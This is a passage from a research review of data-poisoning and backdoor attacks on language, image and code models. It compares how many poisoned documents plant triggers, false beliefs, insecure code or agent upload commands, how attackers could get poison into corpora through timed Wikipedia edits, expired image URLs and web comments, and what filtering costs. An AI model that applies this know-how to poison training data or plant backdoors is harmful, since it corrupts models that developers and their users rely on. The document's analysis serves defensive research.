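| Triggered examples | Balanced accuracy, weakest model | Balanced accuracy, strongest model |
|---|---|---|
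| 10 | 49% | 52% |
| 100 | 53% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 94% |

No model reached 95%, even with 10,000 triggered examples. The number lists always made up a tenth of the training mixture, so clean data grew along with the poison. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of poison count from that of poison rate.

The models failed to learn a harder rule, in which the trigger depended on the remainder when a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers was divided by 1,024. Balanced accuracy on new lists stayed between 48% and 52% at every sample size. With 10,000 triggered examples, it reached 82% to 87% on the training lists, so the models had memorized examples without finding the rule. Kaneko proves more generally that an attacker can't use labelled examples to plant a rule that training is unable to learn, because a training run that plants a rule this way is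 itself a method of learning it.

### Input length as a trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as a trigger. The poisoned examples were ordinary texts of the right length with the attacker's label, and contained no unusual words. With 90 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, classifiers chose the attacker's category on an average of 91.4% of triggered inputs (±8.5 points). An unpoisoned model already chose that category 25% of the time, so the backdoor added less than the 91.4% suggests.

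This is close to the 50 to 90 examples that GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn the language switch from a rare phrase. Length seems to be an easy trigger for a language model to learn because the model has to track the positions of its tokens anyway. Wen and colleagues could tell long inputs from short ones from the early layers of either a clean or a poisoned model. This signal weakened towards the output in the clean model but remained perfectly readable in the poisoned one. The poisoned model therefore only had to learn to connect an existing signal to a new response.

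Unlike a rare phrase, a given length can also occur in clean data. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding correctly labelled examples that met the length condition.

| Trigger | ASR with 20 conflicting examples | ASR with 50 | ASR with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact length | 96.9% | 96.7% | 78.1% |
| Any length within a band | 98.1% | 96.2% | 86.7% |
| Any length above a threshold | 98.0% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

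Clean data that contains the trigger can thus weaken a backdoor, as the explanation based on rare triggers predicts, although this result comes from small-scale fine-tuning. The threshold trigger held up best, probably because the model could combine evidence from poisoned examples of many lengths.

Combining length with a rare word was harder. Wen and colleagues used 3,000 clean examples and three sets of 300. One set had only the word, one had only the right length, and one had both along with the malicious response. The model still began to respond to the word in texts that were too short, because the word was more conspicuous than the length. Sampling more counterexamples with lengths just below the threshold largely corrected this. The attacker could therefore make the trigger more selective by changing which examples the model trained on, without necessarily adding more malicious ones.

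### From gibberish to actions

Souly and colleagues group target behaviours by how they change the model's output. The simplest group includes gibberish, a fixed hostile phrase and repetition of the prompt. Switching to German is outside this group. So are false beliefs and insecure code, which require the model to change particular details and leave the rest of its answer intact.

Researchers have to measure each behaviour differently, which makes the counts hard to compare.

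| Target behaviour | Usual measure | Example of an amount that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Rise in perplexity after the trigger | 250 documents in pretraining |
| Switch to German | Share of outputs in German | 50 to 90 examples in fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Another model judges whether the answer complies | About 30 examples in fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by a fitted formula |
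| False belief | Probability of a false statement compared with its rival, or another model's judgement of answers | 260,000 tokens in pretraining, for a shift of 9.5 points |
| Secret upload by an agent | Whether the agent issues the command | Usually 1,000 or more examples in fine-tuning |

The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't rise steadily with complexity. Llama learned to comply with harmful requests from fewer examples than GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn to switch languages. Differences between the models could explain this, but compliance may also be easier to learn than it seems, since a chat model can often already write the answers it refuses to give.

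Zhang and colleagues provide a better comparison because they planted several behaviours in the same models and corpus. Harmful compliance would have needed more than a hundred times as much poison as gibberish did to survive post-training. Complexity can't explain all of that difference, since safety training worked directly against compliance but not against gibberish.

Agent backdoors have needed the most poison, in both *SilentCall* and Hu and colleagues' pretraining runs. But these experiments also differ from the gibberish runs in their triggers, document lengths and tests. An experiment that held those fixed and changed only the behaviour would show how much of the increase comes from the behaviour's complexity.

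### False beliefs compete with clean text

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a false claim usually doesn't use a trigger, because the claim is meant to reach anyone who asks about the subject. Clean text may discuss that subject thousands of times, and every correct statement trains the model against the false one, which doesn't happen with a rare trigger phrase.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of a study by Alber, Yang and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, describes a simulated attack that placed false medical information in a popular training data set. The data set was the Pile, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team's leader, Eric Oermann, works. The false information was AI-generated. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and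 common open-source benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The researchers replaced training tokens, according to the news report *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, so the percentage is a share of tokens.

Such a small share of a corpus can still be a large share of the text on one subject. If clean text about a certain treatment made up 0.01% of a corpus, poison equal to 0.001% of the corpus would be a tenth as much text. The result therefore doesn't show that clean text offers no protection. A percentage alone also can't show whether the attack would need more misinformation in a larger corpus.

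A simple formula shows how competition could bring dilution back. Let c be the number of documents needed to teach a claim that nothing contradicts, ρ the number of contradicting clean documents per billion tokens, and D the corpus size in billions of tokens. If it takes r poisoned documents to offset each contradicting one, the attacker needs

k = c + rρD

For illustration, the table sets c at 250 and r at 1.

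| Contradicting documents per billion tokens | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rare trigger) | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 (obscure subject) | 262 | 510 | 15,250 |
| 100 (common subject) | 1,450 | 26,250 | about 1.5 million |

For a common subject, the second term soon dominates, and the number of poisoned documents needed grows almost in proportion to the corpus. An attacker would do better with a subject that few people write about. How the poison is written could matter too, because models don't necessarily weigh all documents equally. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models resolved conflicting claims by how often each appeared or by how trustworthy its source looked, so convincing text would lower r.

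### How firmly a model holds a planted belief

Slocum and colleagues studied how deeply a model accepts false claims planted in its training data. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assumed the claim was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on those documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They tested much more than whether the model would repeat the claim.

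One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate quantities that depended on the false temperature. In other tests, they told the model that it had been trained on something false, or had a second model argue with it for four turns. They also checked whether the model's internal activations represented the claim the same way as true statements.

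The 24 claims ranged from invented recent events to contradictions of basic science. With the same number of documents, most of the plausible claims held up under challenge and shaped the model's answers to related questions. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

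The number of poisoned documents stayed fixed while the outcome changed with the claim, which supports the idea that existing knowledge makes a false belief harder to implant. But this doesn't show that the amount of contradicting text was the cause, because a false law of gravity also conflicts with many other facts the model has learned, while an invented sports story conflicts with few.

*Believe It or Not* used 40,000 documents for every claim in its main experiments, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 per claim in comparable fine-tuning. Neither figure is a measured minimum for instilling a false belief. The beliefs also came from fine-tuning, so these results don't show how many documents would have the same effect when mixed into a web corpus.

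Graf and colleagues' pretraining runs come closer to that situation, though their test of belief is much shallower. For each pair of rival companies or products, they poisoned the data with 40 short texts and tested the model on 20 others. Each text had about 50 tokens, so even at the lowest poison rate the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on each of the 40 roughly 260 times. This shifted how often the model preferred the attacker's brand by 11 points, which does not show that it had acquired a belief that would survive argument.

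### A larger constant or a growing number

One claim is that a complex backdoor needs a larger constant number of poisoned documents, for example 10,000 where a simple one needs 250. A separate claim is that the number needed rises as the corpus grows. In the formula k = c × D^a / N^b, the first claim is about c and the second is about a.

The difference matters most for very large training runs. Ten thousand documents of the same average length as the gibberish documents would make up 0.0065% of a 260-billion-token corpus, but only about 0.0001% of a 15-trillion-token one. An attack that needs a larger fixed number of documents takes more work, but the poisoned share of the data still shrinks as the corpus grows.

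There is fairly good evidence that more complex triggers and behaviours need more poisoned examples. Kaneko's models needed more examples for triggers with more strings, and *SilentCall* had a much higher threshold than the simpler fine-tuning attacks. There is little evidence on whether the number needed for complex backdoors grows with the amount of clean data, and it is slightly against growth. *SilentCall* varied its clean data fourfold, and success still followed the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Neither of Kaneko's trigger experiments tested growth, because they did not vary clean data separately from the poison.

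Whether false beliefs need more poison is still an open question. We can't tell from the brand-preference runs by Graf and colleagues, because model size and the amount of clean data increased together.

The strongest sign that larger training sets need more poisoned documents comes from *Hubble*, where models memorized inserted text less when the corpus was larger. But the inserted passages and biographies were not false claims competing with true ones. A better test would plant false claims about common and obscure subjects in corpora of different sizes, while keeping the model the same. If competition from true claims is the cause, the number of documents needed should rise steeply with corpus size for the common subjects and much less for the obscure ones.

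## Do image and code models show the same pattern?

Image and code models can also learn a planted behaviour from a few hundred poisoned samples, and sometimes from far fewer. The evidence that the number needed stays constant as clean data grows is weaker than for language models, because few studies varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. In one image generator, the number needed rose in direct proportion to the amount of clean data on the same subject. Clean text may compete with planted false beliefs in a similar way.

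### Models that match images with text

An image-text model learns which captions belong to which pictures. The best-known design, OpenAI's CLIP, has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. In contrastive training, the software takes a batch of B captioned images and calculates a similarity score s_ij between every image i and every caption j. The loss for image i is

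−ln( exp(s_ii) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_iB)) )

The loss falls when the image's score with its own caption rises or its scores with the other captions fall. The trained model can classify a new picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat".

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested two attacks on a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. Each poisoned sample is an image with a caption chosen by the attacker. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one particular image by pairing it with many captions that describe something else. The captions have to vary because the model could otherwise fit the poisoned samples by changing the caption's embedding instead of the image's. In the backdoor attack, the trigger is a patch that covers less than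 1% of any image.

Targeted poisoning succeeded in 40% of the trained models with only three poisoned pairs. The backdoor attack needed more, reaching a 50% attack success rate with 300 pairs. Training made 30 passes over the data, so each model processed a poisoned pair 9,000 times in the 300-pair case.

Carlini and Terzis also tried targeted poisoning on a different dataset, of 15 million pairs, where 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. That is half the success rate of three poisoned pairs in 3 million, even though the poison rate was the same and the count was five times higher. Neither the rate nor the count alone explains the drop. The two datasets contain different images, and each success rate comes from 32 models, so the images or chance could explain part of the gap.

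### A fixed count and sixty times the clean data

Four years before the 72-model experiment on language models, Carlini and Terzis fixed the number of poisoned examples and varied the amount of clean data. They trained eight models for each setting, using 50,000 to 3 million pairs with either 75 or 300 poisoned ones.

Measuring ASR precisely would have taken too many models, so they measured how similar the patch made unrelated images look to the model:

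z = (average similarity with the patch − average similarity without it) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary images. The printed formula divides by the variance, but the paper describes the results in standard deviations. Two random images typically had a similarity of about 0.1. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, the patch raised the similarity to 0.78, which gives a z of about 5.

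| Pairs in training set | 300 poisoned pairs | 75 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6%, strong backdoor | 0.15%, strong backdoor |
| 1 million | 0.03%, strong backdoor | 0.0075%, strong backdoor |
| 2 million | 0.015%, strong backdoor | 0.00375%, weaker backdoor |
| 3 million | 0.01%, strong backdoor | 0.0025%, weaker backdoor |

Carlini and Terzis conclude that once there are enough poisoned samples, the data set can grow without weakening the attack, but a constant required rate fits their results just as well. Every setting with at least 0.0075% poison produced a strong backdoor, and every setting with 0.00375% or less produced a weaker one, so a required rate of about 0.005% would explain the whole table. Ruling that out requires a rate that fails on a small data set but works on a large one, as happened in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues. A useful test here would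 be five poisoned pairs among 50,000, a rate of 0.01%, which should produce a strong backdoor if the rate is what matters.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) provides better evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters. It held the poison rate fixed, so the number of poisoned samples grew with the data set. Attack success rose quickly as that number grew and then levelled off, whereas it should have stayed level throughout if only the rate mattered. However, the larger data sets may also have produced better models, which may be easier to poison.

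Carlini and Terzis found some support for that last point. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. Models with 5 million parameters sometimes did, with z ranging from 0.3 to 5.4. At 30 million parameters, z was always between 5.1 and 5.9. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may reflect a minimum capacity that any modern model exceeds.

The trigger's position and size also mattered. With 75 poisoned pairs, the models learned a patch that always appeared in the same corner (z of 2.5) but not one that moved around the image (z near zero). Above 300 pairs, the moving patch gave the stronger backdoor. A 2-by-2-pixel patch never worked at 75 pairs, but a 4-by-4 patch did. A more visible trigger can therefore make up for having fewer poisoned pairs, though patches larger than 16 by 16 brought no clear gain.

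In later work on the same 3-million-pair set, the number of poisoned pairs needed varies widely. *CleanCLIP* (2023) reports an attack success rate of 95.26% with only 75 poisoned pairs and 99.26% with 1,500, using a similar patch trigger. Carlini and Terzis reached only 50% with 300, so something other than the count must explain the gap. In *CleanCLIP*, fine-tuning on labelled images removed the backdoor regardless of the number of poisoned pairs. *ToxicTextCLIP*, which poisons the captions so that a search returns the wrong image, needed about 75 samples for a word trigger and 250 for a sentence trigger.

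An image-text model can acquire a backdoor even without an attacker. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an unintentional backdoor in the original 3-million-pair set and showed that a popular open model had learned it.

### How text guides an image generator

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. During training, the software adds random noise ε to an image and asks the model to predict that noise from the noisy image x_t and the caption c. The loss is the squared error

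‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the model's prediction and t indicates how much noise there is. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes its predicted noise in many small steps. The prompt enters through layers called cross-attention, which link regions of the picture to words. If the training data pair the word "dog" with pictures of cats, the word starts to steer the picture towards a cat.

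Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used this in *Nightshade* to attack ordinary words, with no special trigger. Each poisoned sample was again an image with a caption. They proposed the method partly as a tool for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission.

They attacked four image generators. They trained one from scratch on 1 million captioned images, since training a larger one would have cost too much. The other three (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) were already trained, and they updated these on 100,000 new captioned images, as developers often do. The attacks targeted 121 concepts, including everyday objects and art styles.

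With plainly mislabelled images, 500 poisoned pairs gave an ASR of 77% in the model trained from scratch, and 1,000 gave 92%, as judged by an image classifier. The three already trained models needed about 750 for 85%. Shan and colleagues also tested images altered so that people still saw a dog but the model's internal features resembled those of a cat. They chose images and captions that all pushed the model in the same direction. Together, these changes cut the number of poisoned pairs needed to about 100, and 50 gave an ASR of 70% to 80%.

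These rates count every picture that the classifier assigned to something other than the requested concept. A dog too malformed to recognize counts as a success even if it doesn't look like a cat, so this test is easier to pass than one that requires a particular output.

### Clean images of the same subject

Shan and colleagues argue that so few samples are enough because each concept accounts for only a small part of a huge data set. In a popular set of 600 million captioned images, "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, and more than 92% of concepts appear in less than 0.04% of them. Clean images of dogs and similar animals dilute the effect of a poisoned dog image, but images of bridges or teapots hardly do.

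To test this, they added clean images related to a concept to the training data of the from-scratch model and measured how many poisoned images were needed for a 90% attack success rate. That number rose linearly with the number of related clean images, averaging 2% of it. In the formula suggested earlier for false beliefs, k = c + rρD, this corresponds to an r of about 0.02 if c is small.

The table applies the 2% figure to the set of 600 million. This assumes that someone trains a model from scratch on the whole set and that a result from a set of about 1 million also holds for the larger set, which nobody has tested.

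| Concept | Share of images on related subjects | Clean images | Poisoned images at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | about 1,400 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| Night | 1.69% | about 10.1 million | about 203,000 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | about 19.7 million | about 394,000 |

Poisoning "portrait" takes a share of the whole training set more than 270 times as large as poisoning "alien" does. Neither a percentage of the training set nor a single count is therefore a good measure of an attack on a concept. If the training set grew tenfold with the same mix of subjects, every number in the last column would grow tenfold.

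For a rare trigger, the same formula gives a constant count, so the two patterns are compatible. The image result is the clearest measurement of such competition in any of these models, but it doesn't establish that text models behave the same way.

The three finished models seem to break the 2% rule. They had already trained on an average of 986,000 clean images per concept, so by that rule an attack would need nearly 20,000 poisoned ones, but about 100 were enough. This is probably because the models had trained on the clean images earlier, and the poison arrived in a small update. If 0.1% of the captions in such an update mention dogs, the update contains only about 100 clean pictures of dogs. The poison's effect seems to depend on how much clean data on the same subject is in the same stage of training. A developer who updates a finished model with a small batch of fresh web data may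 therefore be more exposed than one who trains from scratch on everything.

Further training on clean images did little to undo the poisoning, at least over a short period. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples and then trained it on another 200,000 clean ones, but the attack success rate was still 84%.

Poisoning one subject, such as "dog", also damages related ones, such as "puppy". In Stable Diffusion XL, 100 poisoned images of one concept gave an attack success rate of 85% for that concept, 76% for its closest neighbours, 22% for more distant ones and 5% for unrelated ones. Clean pictures of puppies therefore probably weaken an attack on "dog", as clean pictures of dogs do. Consistent with this, the number of images on related subjects predicted attack success better than the number of captions containing the exact word.

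Ruining the model for every prompt took far more poison. Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 poisoned samples each, which put 25,000 poisoned pairs alongside 100,000 clean ones. The standard score for how well pictures match their prompts then fell from 0.33 to 0.24. A model that outputs random noise scores 0.20. As with general degradation in language models, this damage takes a large share of the data.

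### Newer attacks on image generators

More recent work on diffusion models mostly reports percentages. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes a triggered backdoor in two versions of Stable Diffusion. On general photographs, the attack success rate was 98% to 100% with 5% of the data poisoned and 90% to 91% with 1% poisoned. On portraits, the newer version reached 98% with 1% poisoned but only 74% with 5%, so a higher poisoning rate didn't reliably make the attack more successful.

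*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) plants a logo in otherwise normal training images so that the model adds the logo to its own pictures without a trigger. The main experiments poisoned 25%, 50% or 100% of the training images. A second model trained on the poisoned model's pictures also reproduced the logo.

Neither of these experiments varied the clean data separately from the poison.

### Code completion

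Code-completion models are language models trained on source code to suggest the next words or lines as a programmer types. A poisoned sample is usually a whole file. The trigger is often an ordinary programming situation, such as choosing an encryption setting, and the target behaviour is an insecure suggestion. Unlike a rare phrase, such a trigger also occurs in clean files, usually with secure code.

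In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues trained models on 2,800 popular code repositories and added 800 to 2,400 poisoned files for most attacks. In a model based on GPT-2, with over 100 million parameters, the attacks made three kinds of insecure choice the first suggestion 100%, 90.5% and 77.4% of the time, up from at most 2.2%. An older type of network was less affected and never suggested the insecure encryption setting first.

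The researchers also tried to limit the attack to a single victim's project. On GPT-2, they raised the poison to 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure example files, but the attack still affected other projects. The insecure encryption setting was the model's top suggestion in 49.5% of cases in the targeted projects and 22.0% elsewhere. They used only one corpus size, so their file counts can't be used to infer how the attack scales with corpus size.

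Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, used much less poison. They fine-tuned models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Their main set had 80,000 Python files, of which 160 were poisoned (16 versions of each of 10 files). They tried to plant four common security flaws and counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions contained the flaw.

When the poisoned files showed the insecure code openly, the smaller model produced it for an average of 41.9% of new prompts. Hiding the poison in comments, which many security scanners ignore, worked about as well (41.3%). When the poison omitted part of the insecure code, so that the model had to fill it in from the context, the rate was 20.4%. This fits the pattern that attacks teaching harder behaviours need more poison, or succeed less often with the same amount. More passes over the data didn't help.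 For one flaw, success with the poison in comments fell from 77.5% after two passes to 50% after ten.

The 160 files were 0.2% of the training set, but a far larger share of the code for the same task. We can use the number of relevant files that Aghakhani and colleagues found in a similar sample to estimate how many clean training files contained the secure version.

| Flaw | Clean files with secure version (estimate) | Insecure version in all collected code | Result of attacks |
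|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs on a web page) | about 460 | 7 occurrences | Least successful |
| Unsafe loading of data | about 300 | 87 occurrences | Among the most successful |
| Path traversal (visitors can read private files) | about 30 | 504 occurrences | Among the most successful |

Aghakhani and colleagues say the cross-site scripting case was difficult because the model had hardly encountered the insecure code before. Competition from secure code could explain the difficulty equally well, since this case had the most clean files opposing the poison. Three cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Clean data may well hinder the poison where it shows the secure choice and help it where the model has already learned the insecure one from it.

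They also used a set of 160,000 files, but a twofold range is too narrow to establish how the required count grows.

### Coding agents

Newer work on code still sets poison budgets as percentages. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) studies which samples an attacker should poison and caps them at 1% of the training set. Because such a budget grows with the data set, experiments that use it can't show whether an attack on a larger data set needs more poisoned samples.

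Researchers have since turned to agents that run commands as well as suggest code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes how poisoned data sets and model files can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. The best counts for agents still come from *SilentCall* for fine-tuning and from Hu and colleagues for pretraining.

### Which experiments tested scaling

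Only two of the image and code experiments in the table provide direct evidence on how the number of poisoned examples required changes with the amount of clean data. Carlini and Terzis varied the size of the whole data set, and Shan and colleagues varied the number of clean images of one subject.

| Model | Study | Target behaviour | Poisoned samples | Training set | Did clean data vary separately? |
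|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text | Carlini and Terzis | Misclassify one image | 3 (40% success); 15 (20%) | 3 million pairs; 15 million pairs | No, two different sets |
| Image-text | Carlini and Terzis | Misclassify any image with a patch | 75 or 300 | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | Yes |
| Image-text | *CleanCLIP* | Misclassify any image with a patch | 75 to 1,500 | 3 million pairs | No, one size |
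| Image-text | *ToxicTextCLIP* | Return the wrong image in a search | 75 (word) or 250 (sentence) | Several sizes | No, fixed rate |
| Diffusion | Shan and colleagues | Wrong picture for an ordinary word | about 100 | 1 million pairs, or an update of 100,000 | Yes, for clean images on the same subject |
| Diffusion | *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* | Attacker's picture after a trigger | 1% to 5% of data | Two image sets | No |
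| Diffusion | *Silent Branding Attack* | Add a logo | 25% to 100% of data in main tests | Small enough to poison a quarter or more | No |
| Code | Schuster and colleagues | Insecure setting | 800 to 2,400 files in most attacks | 2,800 repositories | No, one size |
| Code | Aghakhani and colleagues | Insecure code | 160 files | 80,000 files in main tests | Too narrow a range to show growth |

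## What does it cost to plant a few hundred documents, and what does it cost to find them?

Getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set takes far more than 250 attempts, because most web text never ends up in one. The available estimates imply about 4,000 Wikipedia edits or about 190,000 attempted comments on ordinary web pages. A developer can't find 250 documents among billions by hand, but removing somewhat more than half of the poisoned ones might be enough to stop the attack. Automated screening costs little compared with training, but knowing what to screen for is a harder problem.

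### Documents published and documents trained on

The poison counts in the experiments are numbers of documents that the model trained on. An attacker on the open web controls only what gets published. A crawler then has to collect the page, the extraction software has to keep the planted text, the filters have to let it through, and the developer has to include it in the final sample. If a share p of the planted documents survives all of this, an attacker who needs k documents in training must publish

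n = k / p

For k = 250, an attacker has to plant 2,500 documents if p, the share that survives, is 10%, and 250,000 if p is 0.1%. Because p is the product of the survival rates at each stage, a single stage that removes almost every document can make p tiny.

Anthropic argues that attackers have always been limited mainly by their access to training data, rather than by the exact number of documents they could insert. If so, the finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model helps attackers less than it seems to.

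### Expired web addresses and Wikipedia

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied two ways an outsider could insert material into well-known data sets. The first targets image collections that consist of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses expire, and whoever buys them can supply different pictures. For $60 a year or less, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of each collection the researchers priced. In one set of about 400 million images, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures.

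To test whether this would be enough, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of that set and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted images 60% of the time, although the attack left the captions unchanged. They also looked for signs of an earlier attack of this kind on two of the collections and found none.

The second attack targets Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made shortly before an article's turn could end up in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it soon afterwards. The attack fails if the edit comes after the article is copied, or so early that someone undoes it first. Using 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end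 up in the snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

If 6.5% of edits end up in a snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to place 250 documents there, and more if later filters removed some of them. This estimate is conservative about how well an attacker could time the edits, but it leaves out bans and rate limits, which Carlini and colleagues expect would prevent an attack on that scale.

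The same 6.5% is a much smaller share of a whole training corpus. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the corpus. Souly and colleagues give a far higher figure, 0.27%, for an earlier version of Dolma. The difference hardly matters for an attack that needs a fixed number of documents, because even 0.004% of a 15-billion-document corpus is about 650,000 documents.

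### What has changed since 2023

Six of the image collections now publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. A user who checks the hashes will reject any replaced picture, but also many harmless ones, because websites often resize or compress their images. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Checking hashes would discard 62% of the pictures still available. Three data sets published after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

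For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They calculated that editors would catch 50% of malicious edits with a five-minute review window and 90% with a one-day window, so a fifth as many would survive the longer review.

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out and has since been replacing its export system. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public work tracker, describes the move to a new data pipeline in 2025. The tracker also records a proposal to deprecate the old exports and a change to the twice-monthly schedule for some files. The new pipeline's stated purpose is to guarantee a level of service, which doesn't establish whether the order of copying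 is still predictable or whether anyone reviews edits before release. The 6.5% is therefore best read as an estimate for the old system.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia is a small and closely watched part of the web. Graf and colleagues asked whether text could also reach a training set through public comment sections, which appear on many kinds of sites. They took stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters that produced Dolma 3. They did not post anything on real sites. The planted comments were short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words.

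| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

The overall survival rate was 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 into the corpus. Most of the loss comes from pages that have no comments. On pages that do have them, about 4% of the planted comments survived, so an attacker who targeted only those pages would need roughly 6,300 attempts.

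Both numbers assume that every site accepts the comment. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comment systems let people post without an account. If the 3.4% in the table includes pages that require an account, and an attacker couldn't post on those, the attacker would need about 820,000 random pages. Spam filters and moderators would raise that number further. The estimate also starts from pages that the crawler had already collected, and leaves out any sampling the developer does afterwards. If the developer trained on only a tenth of the surviving documents, every figure here would be ten times higher.

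Also, 250 pages with a short comment are probably not equivalent to 250 of the documents that Souly and colleagues used, which averaged 1,680 tokens, compared with perhaps 50 for a comment. If the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match the original 420,000 tokens. At a survival rate of 0.13%, that would take more than 6 million attempts.

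Two other findings suggest that p is hard for an attacker to raise. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not increase significantly. The filters mostly judge the whole page, and a comment is only a small part of it. Advertising also puts outsiders' text on other people's pages, but it was useless to an attacker. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because advertisements load separately from the page.

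These results all come from one set of filters, and the large AI companies don't publish theirs. Graf and colleagues point out that developers of models in less widely used languages may be more exposed, since the same number of planted comments makes up a larger share of the available text.

### What a filter has to catch

A developer looking for 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 15 billion can judge a filter by its recall, which is the share of poisoned documents it catches, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of clean documents it flags by mistake. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be very good for most classifiers, the filter would flag 15 million clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones. Reviewing each one for a minute would take a person 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years.

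But the developer doesn't have to read the flagged documents. It can delete them all, and then only recall determines how much poison remains. If a filter with recall R runs on a corpus with k poisoned documents, (1 − R)k are left. Getting that number below some safe level t requires

R > 1 − t/k

In the gibberish experiments 100 documents failed at every model size, so the table uses t = 100.

| Poisoned documents in the corpus | Recall needed to leave fewer than 100 |
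|---|---|
| 250 | above 60% |
| 2,500 | above 96% |
| 50,000 | above 99.8% |
| 500,000 | above 99.98% |

If an attacker has planted only just enough documents for the attack to work, a filter can stop it by catching a modest share of them. Near-perfect recall becomes necessary when the attacker has planted many times the minimum, as Hu and colleagues did in their main runs, which used about 500,000 documents. They write that filters need near-perfect recall because the amount of poison is so small, but a smaller amount lowers the recall needed.

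The formula gives an average, so a developer would want a safety margin. If a filter caught each of 250 documents independently with a probability of 60%, it would leave 100 or more about half the time. At 66%, it would leave fewer than 100 about 97% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because documents from one attacker tend to share a design, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss most of the others. An average recall of 60% across many kinds of attack could mean nearly 100% on some and nearly zero on the rest.

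The safe level is also uncertain because it comes from one simple backdoor. The threshold could be lower or higher for a well-chosen set of documents or a different behaviour.

### Is the attacker's advantage as large as it looks?

The obvious argument for an advantage is that the attacker writes a fixed number of documents while the developer must search a corpus that keeps growing. Screening does become more expensive as the corpus grows, but so does everything else about training. Training takes about 6ND operations, and running a screening model with m parameters over the same text takes about 2mD, so

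screening cost / training cost ≈ 2mD / 6ND = m / 3N

Screening and training costs both scale with the corpus size D, so D cancels out of their ratio. Screening the training set of a 13-billion-parameter model with a 100-million-parameter classifier would add about 0.26% to the cost of training. If the developer screened the text before ordinary filters had removed 95% of it, the screening cost would be 20 times higher, or about 5% of the training cost. A 7-billion-parameter screener, which might recognise subtler poison, would add 18% even on the filtered corpus. For a given screener, the relative cost falls as the trained model gets larger.

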